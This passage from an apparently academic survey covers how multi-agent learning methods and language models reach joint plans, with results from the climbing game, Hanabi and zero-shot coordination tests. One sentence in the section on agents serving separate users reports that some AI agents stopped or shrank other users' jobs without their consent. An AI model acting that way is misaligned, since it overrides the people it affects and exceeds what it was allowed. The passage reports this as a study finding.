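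This trap depends on the safe actions, row 1 and column 3. Without them, each player would have two actions, with payoffs of 11 and 7 at the equilibria and −30 for a mismatch. Row 3 would then average −9.5 with a random partner and row 2 would average −11.5, so learners starting at even odds would reach 11 despite the penalty.

### Results in the climbing and penalty games

The second game is the penalty game, in which *k* is zero or negative.

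| Penalty game | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | *k* | 0 | 10 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 10 | 0 | *k* |

Against a random partner, rows 1 and 3 each average (10 + *k*)/3, while row 2 averages 2/3. So when *k* is below −8, row 2 is at first the most attractive row, and column 2 the most attractive column.

In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had agents play each game 25 times in a row and added up the rewards. They compared their method with three strong policy gradient methods, MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO. MAPPO updates the agents' policies individually, using a shared estimate of future reward, while HAPPO and HATRPO update the agents one after another.

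| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game, *k* = 0 | Penalty game, *k* = −25 to −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAPPO** | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| **HAPPO** | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| **HATRPO** | 150 | 250 | 50 |
| **Optimistic method** | 275 | 250 | 250 |

In the climbing game, a total of 175 is 7 per round, and 275 is 11 per round. In the penalty game, the standard methods found the best outcome when *k* was 0, but settled on the safe outcome, worth 2 per round, at every penalty of 25 or more. Two methods designed to improve exploration did no better, scoring 175 in the climbing game and 50 in the penalty game.

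The climbing game is better suited to a comparison with team reasoning because it has only one best combination. The penalty game has two, worth 10 each. Team reasoners with no way to tell them apart might pick between them at random, for an average payoff of (10 + *k*)/2. If *k* is below −6, they would do better to choose the combination worth 2. Agents that train together can settle on one of the two best combinations during training, although separately trained pairs may settle on different ones.

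### Centralised critics

Many methods train each agent's policy using a critic, a model that estimates how much reward will follow. A decentralised critic bases its estimate on one agent's observations and actions, while a centralised critic uses those of all the agents. Designers discard the centralised critic after training, so the trained agents still act separately.

A centralised critic does not by itself solve relative overgeneralisation, even though it can represent the climbing game's whole payoff matrix, including the 11. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that a policy receives the same update on average from a centralised critic as from a decentralised one, provided that both are accurate and base their estimates on the agents' histories.

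An agent can change only its own policy, so its update averages the critic's estimates over whatever the partner currently does. When the row agent tries row 3, a centralised critic estimates 11, −30 or 0, depending on the column. Against a random partner, these average −6.33, the same value a decentralised critic would assign to row 3. Individual updates are at least as variable with a centralised critic as with a decentralised one, because the centralised critic's estimate changes with the partner's action. A centralised critic may still be easier to train, but if both critics are accurate, they push the policies in the same direction on average.

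Lyu and colleagues confirmed this by training agents on the climbing game 50 times with each method. With both kinds of critic, the agents settled on row 1 and column 3, worth 5. A controller that chose both agents' actions together always found the pair of actions worth 11.

The outcome worth 5 is not an equilibrium, since the column agent would get 6 by switching to column 2. The agents may have stopped there because policy gradient methods learn slowly about actions they have almost stopped trying. MAPPO, which also has a centralised critic, did better in Zhao and colleagues' experiment but reached only 7.

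### A shared reward makes team benefactors

An independent learner with a shared reward closely resembles a team benefactor. It tries to maximise the group's reward, but it adjusts only its own policy, in response to its partners' current behaviour. In Hi-Lo, both have the same threshold for favouring High. A shared reward alone therefore produces team benefactors without an agency transformation.

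Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, define a team by its reward in this way. Each agent acts on its own observations and receives the average reward of its teammates. They show that such a team can learn to do useful work that brings no direct reward. In one example, an agent must visit one place, which gives no reward, before anyone can collect a reward of *r* at another. An agent on its own gets nothing for the first visit, but in a team of *n* it gets at least *r*/*n* if a teammate is collecting the reward at the time.

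Large teams can learn less effectively than small ones. As a team grows, each agent's reward depends more on its teammates' actions and less on its own, so the agent has more difficulty telling which of its actions helped. A team reasoner who knows the payoffs does not have this difficulty, because she works out her part from the plan rather than from the rewards that followed her past actions.

### Optimistic learning

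Relative overgeneralisation arises because an agent judges an action by its average result, including results that were poor only because the partner was still exploring. Optimistic methods give those poor results less weight. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent raises its estimate of an action's value after a better result but never lowers it after a worse one. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates for its three actions eventually reach 6, 7 and 11, and the column agent's reach 11, 7 and 5, so the agents choose row 3 and column 1.

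These estimates equal the second term in Duijf's formula, the best team payoff still possible given one's own action. A fully optimistic learner therefore behaves like one of Duijf's participatory players with a *γ* of 0. It still chooses alone and maximises its own estimate, but the estimate no longer depends on how often the partner does its part. It needs a further rule when two combinations tie for best, as in the penalty game.

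Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It lowers an estimate after a bad result, but by a smaller fraction than it raises one after a good result. The table shows where the row agent's estimates would settle if its partner kept choosing at random.

| Weight on bad results relative to good ones | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (ordinary averaging)** | 3.67 | −7.67 | −6.33 |
| **1/2** | 4.40 | −3.20 | −1.60 |
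| **1/10** | 5.42 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| **0 (full optimism)** | 6 | 7 | 11 |

Row 3 becomes the most attractive once the weight falls below one seventh. At that point the column agent favours column 1 as well, so both agents move towards the reward of 11.

Lenient learning reduces optimism over time. An agent ignores most bad results early in training, when its partner is likely to be exploring, and gradually shifts to ordinary averaging. By then the partner may have learned its part, so the average is a better estimate of the action's value.

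Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to policy gradient methods, which normally make an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Their optimistic version skips the second kind of update. It outperformed strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, which included simulated robots and a cooking game, and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it discarded the information in bad results.

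Garrido-Merchán argues that optimistic methods are best understood as "equilibrium selection devices". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide a formula that makes this precise. In a game played once, it values an action at:

optimistic value = (1/*β*) × ln(average of e^(*β* × reward))

This is close to the ordinary average when *β* is near 0 and approaches the best possible result as *β* grows. In Hi-Lo, an agent using this formula favours High when its partner's probability of choosing High exceeds 1/(e^*β* + 2). The threshold is 33 per cent for an ordinary learner, 21 per cent when *β* is 1, and 11 per cent when *β* is 2. Two learners that each start with a 20 per cent chance of choosing High would therefore end at Low if *β* is 1 but at High if *β* is 2.

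The threshold never reaches zero, so it is still an equilibrium for both agents to choose Low. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a deterministic policy is a fixed point of their method exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Optimism makes the better equilibrium easier to reach but doesn't remove the worse ones.

The first test used a small grid world where the best joint position carried a penalty of 10 if one agent strayed. An ordinary learner spent most of its time at a safer but worse equilibrium, while the optimistic learner spent most of its time at the best position. In the second test, two agents shared control of a table and had to balance a ball on it. The average scores over ten runs were 169.2 for the best optimistic setting, 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

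Optimism can also mislead agents when rewards are random. An action that gives a reward of 20 once in a hundred attempts and nothing otherwise averages 0.2, but a fully optimistic learner values it at 20. Neural networks' value estimates also contain errors, and a method that favours high estimates tends to pick the ones that are too high. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *QSIM* that the upper limit on this overestimation grows with the square root of the number of agents. When Zhao and colleagues tried hysteretic learning with neural networks in the cooking game, the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst performance.

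Designers can also select an equilibrium by changing when agents explore. In Wang and Wu (2026), *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, each agent forms a belief about the others' policies, plays nearly a best reply to it, and replaces the belief if it does not fit what the others do. Occasionally an agent replaces a belief that does fit, but less often when its payoff is high. If the probability of this is 0.1 raised to the power of the payoff, then in Hi-Lo it is 1 in 10 when both agents choose Low (a payoff of 1) and 1 in 100 when both choose High (a payoff of 2), so the agents leave Low much more readily than High.

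Wang and Wu prove that, under suitable conditions and as such exploration becomes very rare, agents that all use the same rule spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria where the worst-off agent does as well as possible. With a shared reward, these are the best equilibria for the group. The same process can make competing firms collude. In a repeated game where firms choose how much to produce, every firm earns more than the competitive profit, and identical firms can come close to sharing a monopoly's profit, although no firm aims to maximise their joint profit.

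## Learning systems that choose a joint plan

Independent learners with a shared reward can miss the best joint outcome because each one adjusts only its own policy. Other designs evaluate whole combinations of actions, as a team reasoner does. A central controller, the training procedure, or each agent while it acts may do this.

### Learning the value of combinations

A central controller treats the team as a single learner, and each of its actions is a combination of the agents' individual actions. In the climbing game, where two agents can get a payoff of at most 11 but lose 30 if they miscoordinate badly, the controller has nine combinations to try. It records the payoff of each, picks the best (row 3 and column 1), and tells each agent which action to take.

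An agent can know the payoff of every combination and still fail to choose the best one. Claus and Boutilier, who introduced the climbing game, also described joint-action learners. Each observes both agents' actions and learns all nine payoffs. It also estimates from its partner's past choices how likely each column is, and picks the row with the highest average payoff under those estimates. If the partner has chosen at random, the row agent gets the same averages as an independent learner and so chooses row 1. This agent is a team benefactor with full knowledge of the game. Unlike the controller, which takes the highest of the nine payoffs, it averages over what its partner might do before choosing.

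Central control takes more computation as teams grow. Six agents with three actions each have 729 combinations of actions, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion. The controller also has to be able to instruct the agents. Garrido-Merchán warns that one can treat a common-payoff game as a single agent's problem only if a central planner makes the choices. When several combinations tie for best, the single-agent version gives the right value but doesn't determine which combination each agent will aim for when the agents choose separately.

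### A coordinator that hands out rules

When agents have private information they cannot share, a controller cannot simply dictate their actions. In 2013 Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues showed how to plan for such a team by imagining a coordinator who knows only what every agent knows. The coordinator gives each agent a rule that assigns an action to each possible private observation, and the agent applies the rule to what it observed. When the agents next learn something in common, the coordinator updates its beliefs and issues new rules.

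In the version of the rescue example where splitting up carries a penalty of 2, the two rescuers each receive a private signal and then choose a door. Each rescuer has four possible rules: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left, or always go right. The coordinator therefore compares 16 pairs of rules. The table shows three of these pairs before and after a public report that makes the left door 90 per cent likely.

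| Rules | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Both follow their signals** | 5.36 | 5.36 |
| **One follows the signal, the other goes left** | 2 | 6.48 |
| **Both go left** | 0 | 8 |

Before the report, the best plan is for both rescuers to use their signals, but after it, both should ignore them. If the rescuers act on their signals and can see each other's choice of door, the coordinator also learns each signal, because it knows the rules they followed.

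The agents need no real coordinator, because the calculation uses only common information. Each agent can do it alone and reach the same answer, provided they all break ties the same way. Garrido-Merchán classifies the construction as an exact reduction, meaning it preserves both the value of each plan and the set of best plans. The drawback is the number of rules. An agent with two doors and ten possible signals has 1,024 rules, so a pair of such agents has more than a million combinations.

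Bacharach's team reasoner also works out what a planner for the whole group would have each member do. In his circumspect version, each player privately knows whether she thinks as "we", and the plan specifies what she does if so. The planner would not know who had lapsed from thinking this way, so it would allow for every player's chance of lapsing, including that of the player doing the calculation. In the second dilemma, this gives the higher of the two thresholds for cooperating, an omega of 2/3.

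The two theories differ on why an agent may rely on the others. Roth asked what entitles a team reasoner to assume that her partner reasons the same way. An engineer can justify this assumption by installing the same procedure in every agent, but nobody does this for the players in Bacharach's theory.

An experiment with language models illustrates how private information can help a group divide its efforts. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents separately chose which resource to request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. The agents received no number, one common number, or a different number each. Groups running the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no number, 5.12 with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers.

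The common and different numbers came from the same set, so both conditions used the same prompts and differed only in how these were distributed among groups. The number of agents requesting resource A was also nearly the same, at 160 and 158 out of 216. But agents in the same group were more likely to spread out when their numbers differed. A coordinator would choose a rule for using the numbers to spread the agents out, whereas these agents received no joint plan.

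### Value factorisation

Value factorisation trains the agents for the team while leaving each able to choose alone. The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), gives each agent a value for each of its own actions and trains these values so that their sum matches the team's reward:

team value = value of agent 1's action + value of agent 2's action

If the sum is accurate, each agent can pick its own highest-valued action, and together these actions form the best combination. The agents do not need to search all combinations or predict one another's actions. In the first dilemma, the average payoffs of 2, 1.5 and 1 fit a sum exactly, because each cooperator adds 0.5 whatever the other does.

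The payoffs in the climbing game cannot be written exactly as a sum of one value for each agent's action. The table gives the sum with the smallest total squared error when the training data contain every combination of actions equally often.

| Additive fit to the climbing game | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.78 | 1.44 | 8.78 |
| **Row 2** | −10.56 | −9.89 | −2.56 |
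| **Row 3** | −9.22 | −8.56 | −1.22 |

The agents choose row 1 and column 3, which has a fitted value of 8.78 but a reward of only 5. The best combination has a reward of 11 but a fitted value of −9.22. An additive fit to data of this kind always ranks an agent's actions by their average reward with random partners. The agents therefore overgeneralise just as independent learners do at the start of training, even though the method trains them on the team's value.

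QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with any function that rises whenever one agent's value rises. Each agent's best action is still part of the combination with the highest estimate. But the function must rank the rows in the same order whichever column the partner chooses. In the climbing game, row 3 is the best reply to column 1 and the worst reply to column 2, so no such function fits the payoffs. The closest fit to the same data again selects row 1 and column 3.

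In an early comparison, *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) found similar failures in larger games. They trained small neural networks on 100,000 random combinations of actions by six agents. In their version of the climbing game, the team gets 6 if all six agents choose the risky action, nothing if only some do, and 3 if none do. Against random partners, the risky action averages 0.02 and each safe action 0.40, so a network that adds up one value per agent favours the safe actions. A network that valued all 729 combinations directly did not learn the payoffs in the available training time. Only the design that added up values for every pair of agents identified the best combination. A similar design with groups of three gave that combination a large negative value.

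None of the factorisations could represent another game, in which the team is rewarded only if exactly one agent sends a telegram. With a reward of 6 and partners who act at random, an agent receives 0.19 on average if it sends and 0.94 if it stays idle. Each agent therefore prefers to stay idle, and nobody sends the telegram.

### Letting agents see their teammates' choices

Current work also tries to avoid these failures by letting some agents see others' actions before choosing their own. In the climbing game, if the column agent can see which row its partner has picked, it can learn to answer rows 1 and 2 with column 2, and row 3 with column 1. Rows 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 6, 7 and 11 respectively, so the row agent learns to choose row 3.

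Here one agent actually sees the other's choice, whereas a Stackelberg reasoner only imagines that her partner can see hers. Because the design changes the order of play, the agents reach the team's best combination without either having to compare all nine.

*Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides the agents into subteams. Within a subteam, agents choose in sequence and each sees every earlier choice, while different subteams choose independently. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training approaches an equilibrium for any fixed arrangement of which agents see which others' choices, though it may be far from the best policy. If all the agents are in one subteam, training approaches the best policy. Smaller subteams can also come close if the rewards and the environment's changes nearly divide into separate parts, one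 for each subteam.

In a small game with five agents, a single team of five and a split into one and four did best, followed by a split into two and three, and then by independent choices. More links did not always help, since with three agents a split into one and two did slightly worse than no links. In a harder task, 15 predators chased prey. Chen and colleagues compared linking every pair of predators, which needs 105 links, with a selective method that linked predators close together and used at most 50 links. The selective method did best and full linking did worst.

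### Agents that infer the plan while acting

In another line of research, each agent works out a joint plan during the task. An early model, by Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2016), computes the joint policy that maximises the team's total reward, then derives each agent's policy by averaging over what the others do under that joint policy. The agents also decide whether to cooperate or compete.

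*Too Many Cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to a simulated kitchen where agents chop ingredients, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. The agents know the recipe's sub-tasks and share a reward, but they cannot communicate and have never trained together. In the paper's method, Bayesian Delegation, each agent assigns a probability to every way of dividing the sub-tasks. The agent raises the probability of divisions that would explain what everyone has just done, and acts on the most likely one.

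If an agent has a sub-task to itself, it predicts the others' movements and plans a good reply, much like a level-1 player in cognitive hierarchy theory. If it shares a sub-task, it imagines a central planner controlling everyone on that sub-task, finds a good joint plan, and carries out its own part. It is then reasoning as a team member, but only about that sub-task and the agents working on it. When an agent updates its beliefs, it uses only what an outside observer could see and ignores its private knowledge of its own intentions, a related feature for which Wang and colleagues cite Bacharach and Sugden.

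The researchers tested pairs of identical agents on three recipes in three kitchens, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Method | Average steps | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian Delegation** | 35.3 | 98% |
| **Same starting beliefs, no updating** | 37.6 | 95% |
| **Equal starting probabilities, with updating** | 50.4 | 94% |
| **No shared sub-tasks** | 71.6 | 61% |
| **Ignores what others are doing** | 71.1 | 57% |

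The fourth row comes closest to testing joint planning. The agents in that row also infer what their partners are doing but never plan a sub-task together, so they fail in a kitchen where a counter separates them and they must pass each other food. With two agents, updating beliefs during the task saved about two steps and made less difference than good starting beliefs did. With three agents, it saved about seven steps.

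The "imagined we" model applies team-level reasoning to the choice of goal. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) describes ideal cooperation as a central "we" that directs the agents as if they were its limbs. This "we" exists only in each agent's imagination, and the agents' versions of it may differ slightly. The model therefore needs no group mind, and Radzvilas and Karpus argue the same about team reasoning. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) uses the same idea to interpret a person and a robot assistant as one agent with a single goal, so it doesn't have to model what each thinks the other thinks.

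The first version of the model, for two agents, appeared in 2020. *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) tested the model with three hunters chasing one, two or four stags on a screen. The stags were faster than the hunters, so the hunters had to work together. At each step, an agent draws a target at random, weighted by its beliefs about which stag "we" are chasing, looks up a joint action for catching it, and performs its own part. It then updates its beliefs from the hunters' latest moves. Suppose it starts out thinking that two stags are equally likely to be the target. If the latest moves were three times as likely under a plan to chase the left stag as under a plan to chase the right one, it becomes 75 per cent confident that "we" are chasing the left stag.

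The schema for team reasoning gives no conclusion when several combinations tie for best, as they do when the stags are equally valuable. The hunters' past movements can break the tie, because early movement towards one stag makes everyone more likely to pursue it. This works only if the agents can observe one another over time, so it would not help strangers who play heads or tails once.

Tang and colleagues compared the "imagined we" model with agents that learned from a shared reward, and with 33 people in groups of three. Both kinds of agent used the same policy when there was one stag. For two and four stags, the researchers trained new reward-sharing agents, while the "imagined we" agents kept the one-stag policy and inferred which stag to apply it to. As the number of stags rose, the reward-sharing teams scored less, while the "imagined we" teams' scores did not change significantly.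 People scored highest with four stags, perhaps because two hunters could hold one stag while the third went after another. In the model, all three hunters always go after the same target.

The evidence is mixed on whether the reward-sharing teams kept to one target. With two stags, they spread their touches most evenly, which suggests weak commitment. With four, they concentrated their touches more than people or the "imagined we" teams did, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the reward-sharing teams lacked a consistent goal. *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), a later version of the study, again found that people and "imagined we" teams maintained their performance as the number and speed of the prey varied, while reward-sharing teams did not.

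The researchers take this as evidence that cooperation requires a joint commitment and not just a shared reward. But the agents also differed in prior knowledge. The designers built the "imagined we" agents to pursue one stag together, whereas the reward-sharing agents had to learn this by trial and error, using one particular algorithm. Reward-sharing agents with a better algorithm might learn it too.

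### What training optimises and what agents do in use

In several of these designs, the unit that training optimises differs from the unit that makes decisions afterwards. In *MA-JEPA* (2026), for example, one network predicts the results of all the agents' combined actions during training, and a central critic evaluates them. After training, each agent has only its own observations and policy.

| Design | What training evaluates | What an agent does in use |
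|---|---|---|
| **Independent learners, shared reward** | Each agent's policy, given the others' | Follows its own policy |
| **Value factorisation** | The agents' combined values | Picks its own highest-valued action |
| **Correlated subteams** | A joint policy | Responds to the choices it can see |
| **Central controller** | Combinations of actions | Carries out an instruction |
| **Bayesian Delegation** | No joint training | Plans shared sub-tasks for everyone and does its part |
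| **"Imagined we"** | A joint policy for one target | Infers the team's target and does its part |

Training a joint policy is arguably already an agency transformation. Training scores the agents' actions by their joint result, and each trained agent then does its part without predicting what its partners will do. People also follow plans they made earlier without reconsidering the reasons. Gold's account of team reasoning does not specify what happens in a person's mind, so a similar account could fit a trained team.

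One objection to calling such an agent a team reasoner is that it may have no way to ask what the team should do. Suppose a factorised pair has learned to choose High in Hi-Lo, and someone then swaps the payoffs so that each agent gets 2 if both choose Low. A team reasoner who learns of the swap will choose Low, but the trained agents will keep choosing High until they are trained further. This failure does not show that the factorised agents reason as individuals, because they do not deliberate at all, and an agent trained selfishly would also keep its old policy.

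It is therefore reasonable to say that agency transformation happens in training when the procedure selects a joint policy, and to reserve "team reasoning" for agents that work out their parts from a group plan while they act. Bayesian Delegation meets this stricter standard on shared sub-tasks. The "imagined we" agents meet it in part, since they reason about which goal the team has but take the joint plan from earlier training. Independent learners with a shared reward meet neither standard.

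### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Agents with separate rewards need a reason to accept a joint plan. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each agent proposes an action, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit. The joint proposal binds the agents only if all of them commit; otherwise each acts freely. In the first dilemma, two selfish agents that propose cooperation get 2 each if both commit and 1 each if either declines, so neither can lose by committing. The commitment rule resembles the treaty to which Gold and Sugden compare Sugden's assurance condition, but it changes the game by adding the option of a binding agreement and leaves the agents' payoffs and individual reasoning the same.

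Many AI agents now act for different users without any such agreement. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with a team of agents serving one user each. The study tested five language models in 77 scenarios where users with their own goals, and no common one, competed for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table gives results for two models when the separate agents could exchange messages.

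| Task | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing a computing budget** | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Merging code before a deadline** | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Booking urgent patients, with facts spread over several calls** | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In a fourth task, which involved group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

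Replacing many agents with one simultaneously changes whose interests the decision-maker serves, what it knows, and which actions it can choose together. Missing information explains some of the gap. In the group bookings, the user's request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often not read it before ordering. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block.

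In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams often failed to act on what they knew. In 80 per cent of the urgent cases they missed when the facts came in over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts that made the case urgent. Telling the agents to insist on same-day appointments and to act on information from other callers raised the teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

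The main difficulty with the computing budget seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value raised the teams of four and eight above the single agent's score. GPT and Qwen agents sometimes stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent, and their groups usually scored higher when they did.

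The code-merging task comes closest to testing team reasoning. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. This could mean that each agent worked out a plan from the common ranking and did its part, or that each simply obeyed the manager's priorities. A clearer test would give separate agents the same information and the goal of maximising total value for all users, then compare agents that predict their teammates' choices with agents that plan for the whole group.

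## How trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners

Two agents that trained together may coordinate perfectly just because their habits happen to fit. Pairing each with new partners helps show whether that is the only reason. An agent that works out the group's best plan should find it again with any partner that does the same, while an agent that has only learned a habit will do badly with a partner whose habit is different.

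### Cross-play

Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs to see whether they still cooperate. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents each send one of two symbols, 0 or 1, and score 1 if the symbols match. In one training run, both agents learn to always send 0, and in another, both learn to always send 1. Both pairs score 1 in self-play, where agents play with their training partners, but an agent from one pair scores 0 with an agent from the other.

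Self-play scores do not measure how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. Researchers therefore train several pairs, mix their members, and compare the average cross-play score with the average self-play score. A large gap means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

Team reasoners who had never met would also struggle to match symbols, because two combinations tie for best. A low cross-play score is therefore better evidence of habit when the game has a single best plan. A high score can also mislead, because independent learners that start Hi-Lo at even odds all learn to choose High and so coordinate, even though none of them has compared the four combinations.

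### Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for training agents that will meet strangers, and illustrates it with a game of ten levers. Two players each get 1 if they pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Strangers should pull the tenth, as in the card games with several 10s and a lone 9, because picking one of the nine at random averages only 0.11.

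Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers, because that earns them 1. Other-Play prevents this by relabelling the game. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of swapping actions and observations that leave it unchanged. In every training episode, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling. If both agents always pull the lever they see as number 3, they usually pull different levers. The tenth lever stays in place, because swapping it with another would change the payoffs. Pulling it earns 0.9 every time, so the agents learn to pull it. In the experiment, Other-Play agents also earned 0.9 with partners from other training runs, while self-play agents failed to coordinate with new partners.

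Hu and colleagues then tested the method in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They exchange hints and work together to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers added Other-Play to an existing method called SAD and trained 12 agents of each type.

| Hanabi, 2020 | Self-play | Cross-play |
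|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **SAD with card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four types played about equally well with the partners they had trained with, but ordinary SAD agents were almost useless with SAD agents they had not trained with. One SAD agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Training agents to predict which cards were playable also helped, probably because it encouraged them to act on the cards rather than on private codes.

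Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should adopt if they cannot coordinate on anything else. This is a team reasoner's question, but it is about training rules instead of actions, and the designers answer it instead of the agents. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that Hu and colleagues' answer, Other-Play, is incomplete because it can leave several best policies that are incompatible with one another. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues formalised it, but they concluded that their formalisation does not capture the original aim of the research, which was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

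Independent designers would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) imitated this by varying the implementation details of Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory. They kept the 11 of 22 versions that played well enough with their own partners. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the differences in code hardly mattered. The test covered only one game and one method.

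### Later results in Hanabi

Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that a common training setting can often achieve the same result without this knowledge. The setting is a bonus for keeping choices random, and designers normally use a small one to encourage exploration. The paper illustrates the bonus's effect with this game, in which both agents receive the number in the cell.

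| Shared reward | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that train together can earn 2 each time if they both settle on action 1 or both settle on action 2. If half the pairs settle on each, agents from different pairs average 0 when they meet, so they would do better with action 3, which always earns 1. A large bonus for randomness during training keeps both agents' choices random. Actions 1 and 2 average 1/3 against a random partner, while action 3 earns 1, so the agents come to favour action 3. After training, the designer removes the remaining randomness by having each agent always take its most likely action.

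Forkel and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same joint policy, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. It may still be a poor policy, as they found in Yokai when they made the bonus large enough for all runs to agree.

In Hanabi, however, the method almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play. The next table comes from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), which also paired agents with outside bots, some trained on records of human games and one that follows written conventions used by human players.

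| Hanabi, 2026 | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With human-trained bots | With convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| **Large randomness bonus** | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Programs by Claude Fable 5.1** | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| **The same, given the conventions** | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
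| **Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program** | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, which prevents the pair from developing a private code. The methods in the last three rows use language models that write a policy as a computer program. In the final row, a neural network learns from self-play and is also rewarded for imitating such a program.

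Agents with the large bonus scored almost as well with partners from other training runs as with partners from their own, but they did worse than ordinary agents when paired with the human-trained bots. Training had given them all nearly the same policy, so they played well together but could not adapt to other partners. Cross-play can therefore reveal incompatible habits, but it cannot show whether each agent worked out a plan or they all share a habit. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports a network that scored as well in cross-play as in self-play, although it was trained only by self-play.

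### Language models with new partners

A language model can read the rules of a game and reason about them before it plays, so it could in principle look for the team's best plan without training on that game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one of them, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing anything, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

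If both players think "on" means cat, signalling earns them 10. If strangers are equally likely to agree or disagree about the code, signalling averages 0, so Alice should remove the wall for a sure 5. Most of the models did not reliably remove it. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for a cat, and GPT-5.2 treated it as the one for a dog.

Team reasoners need a reason to assume that their partner reasons as they do, and being paired with an identical copy seems to provide one. But when Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent. It also now turned the light on for every animal, so the light carried no information. Copies did better in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which used one-shot games without communication. Several models beat the equilibrium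 score in most types of two-player game, especially those that reward matching, but most models scored below it in team games with three actions.

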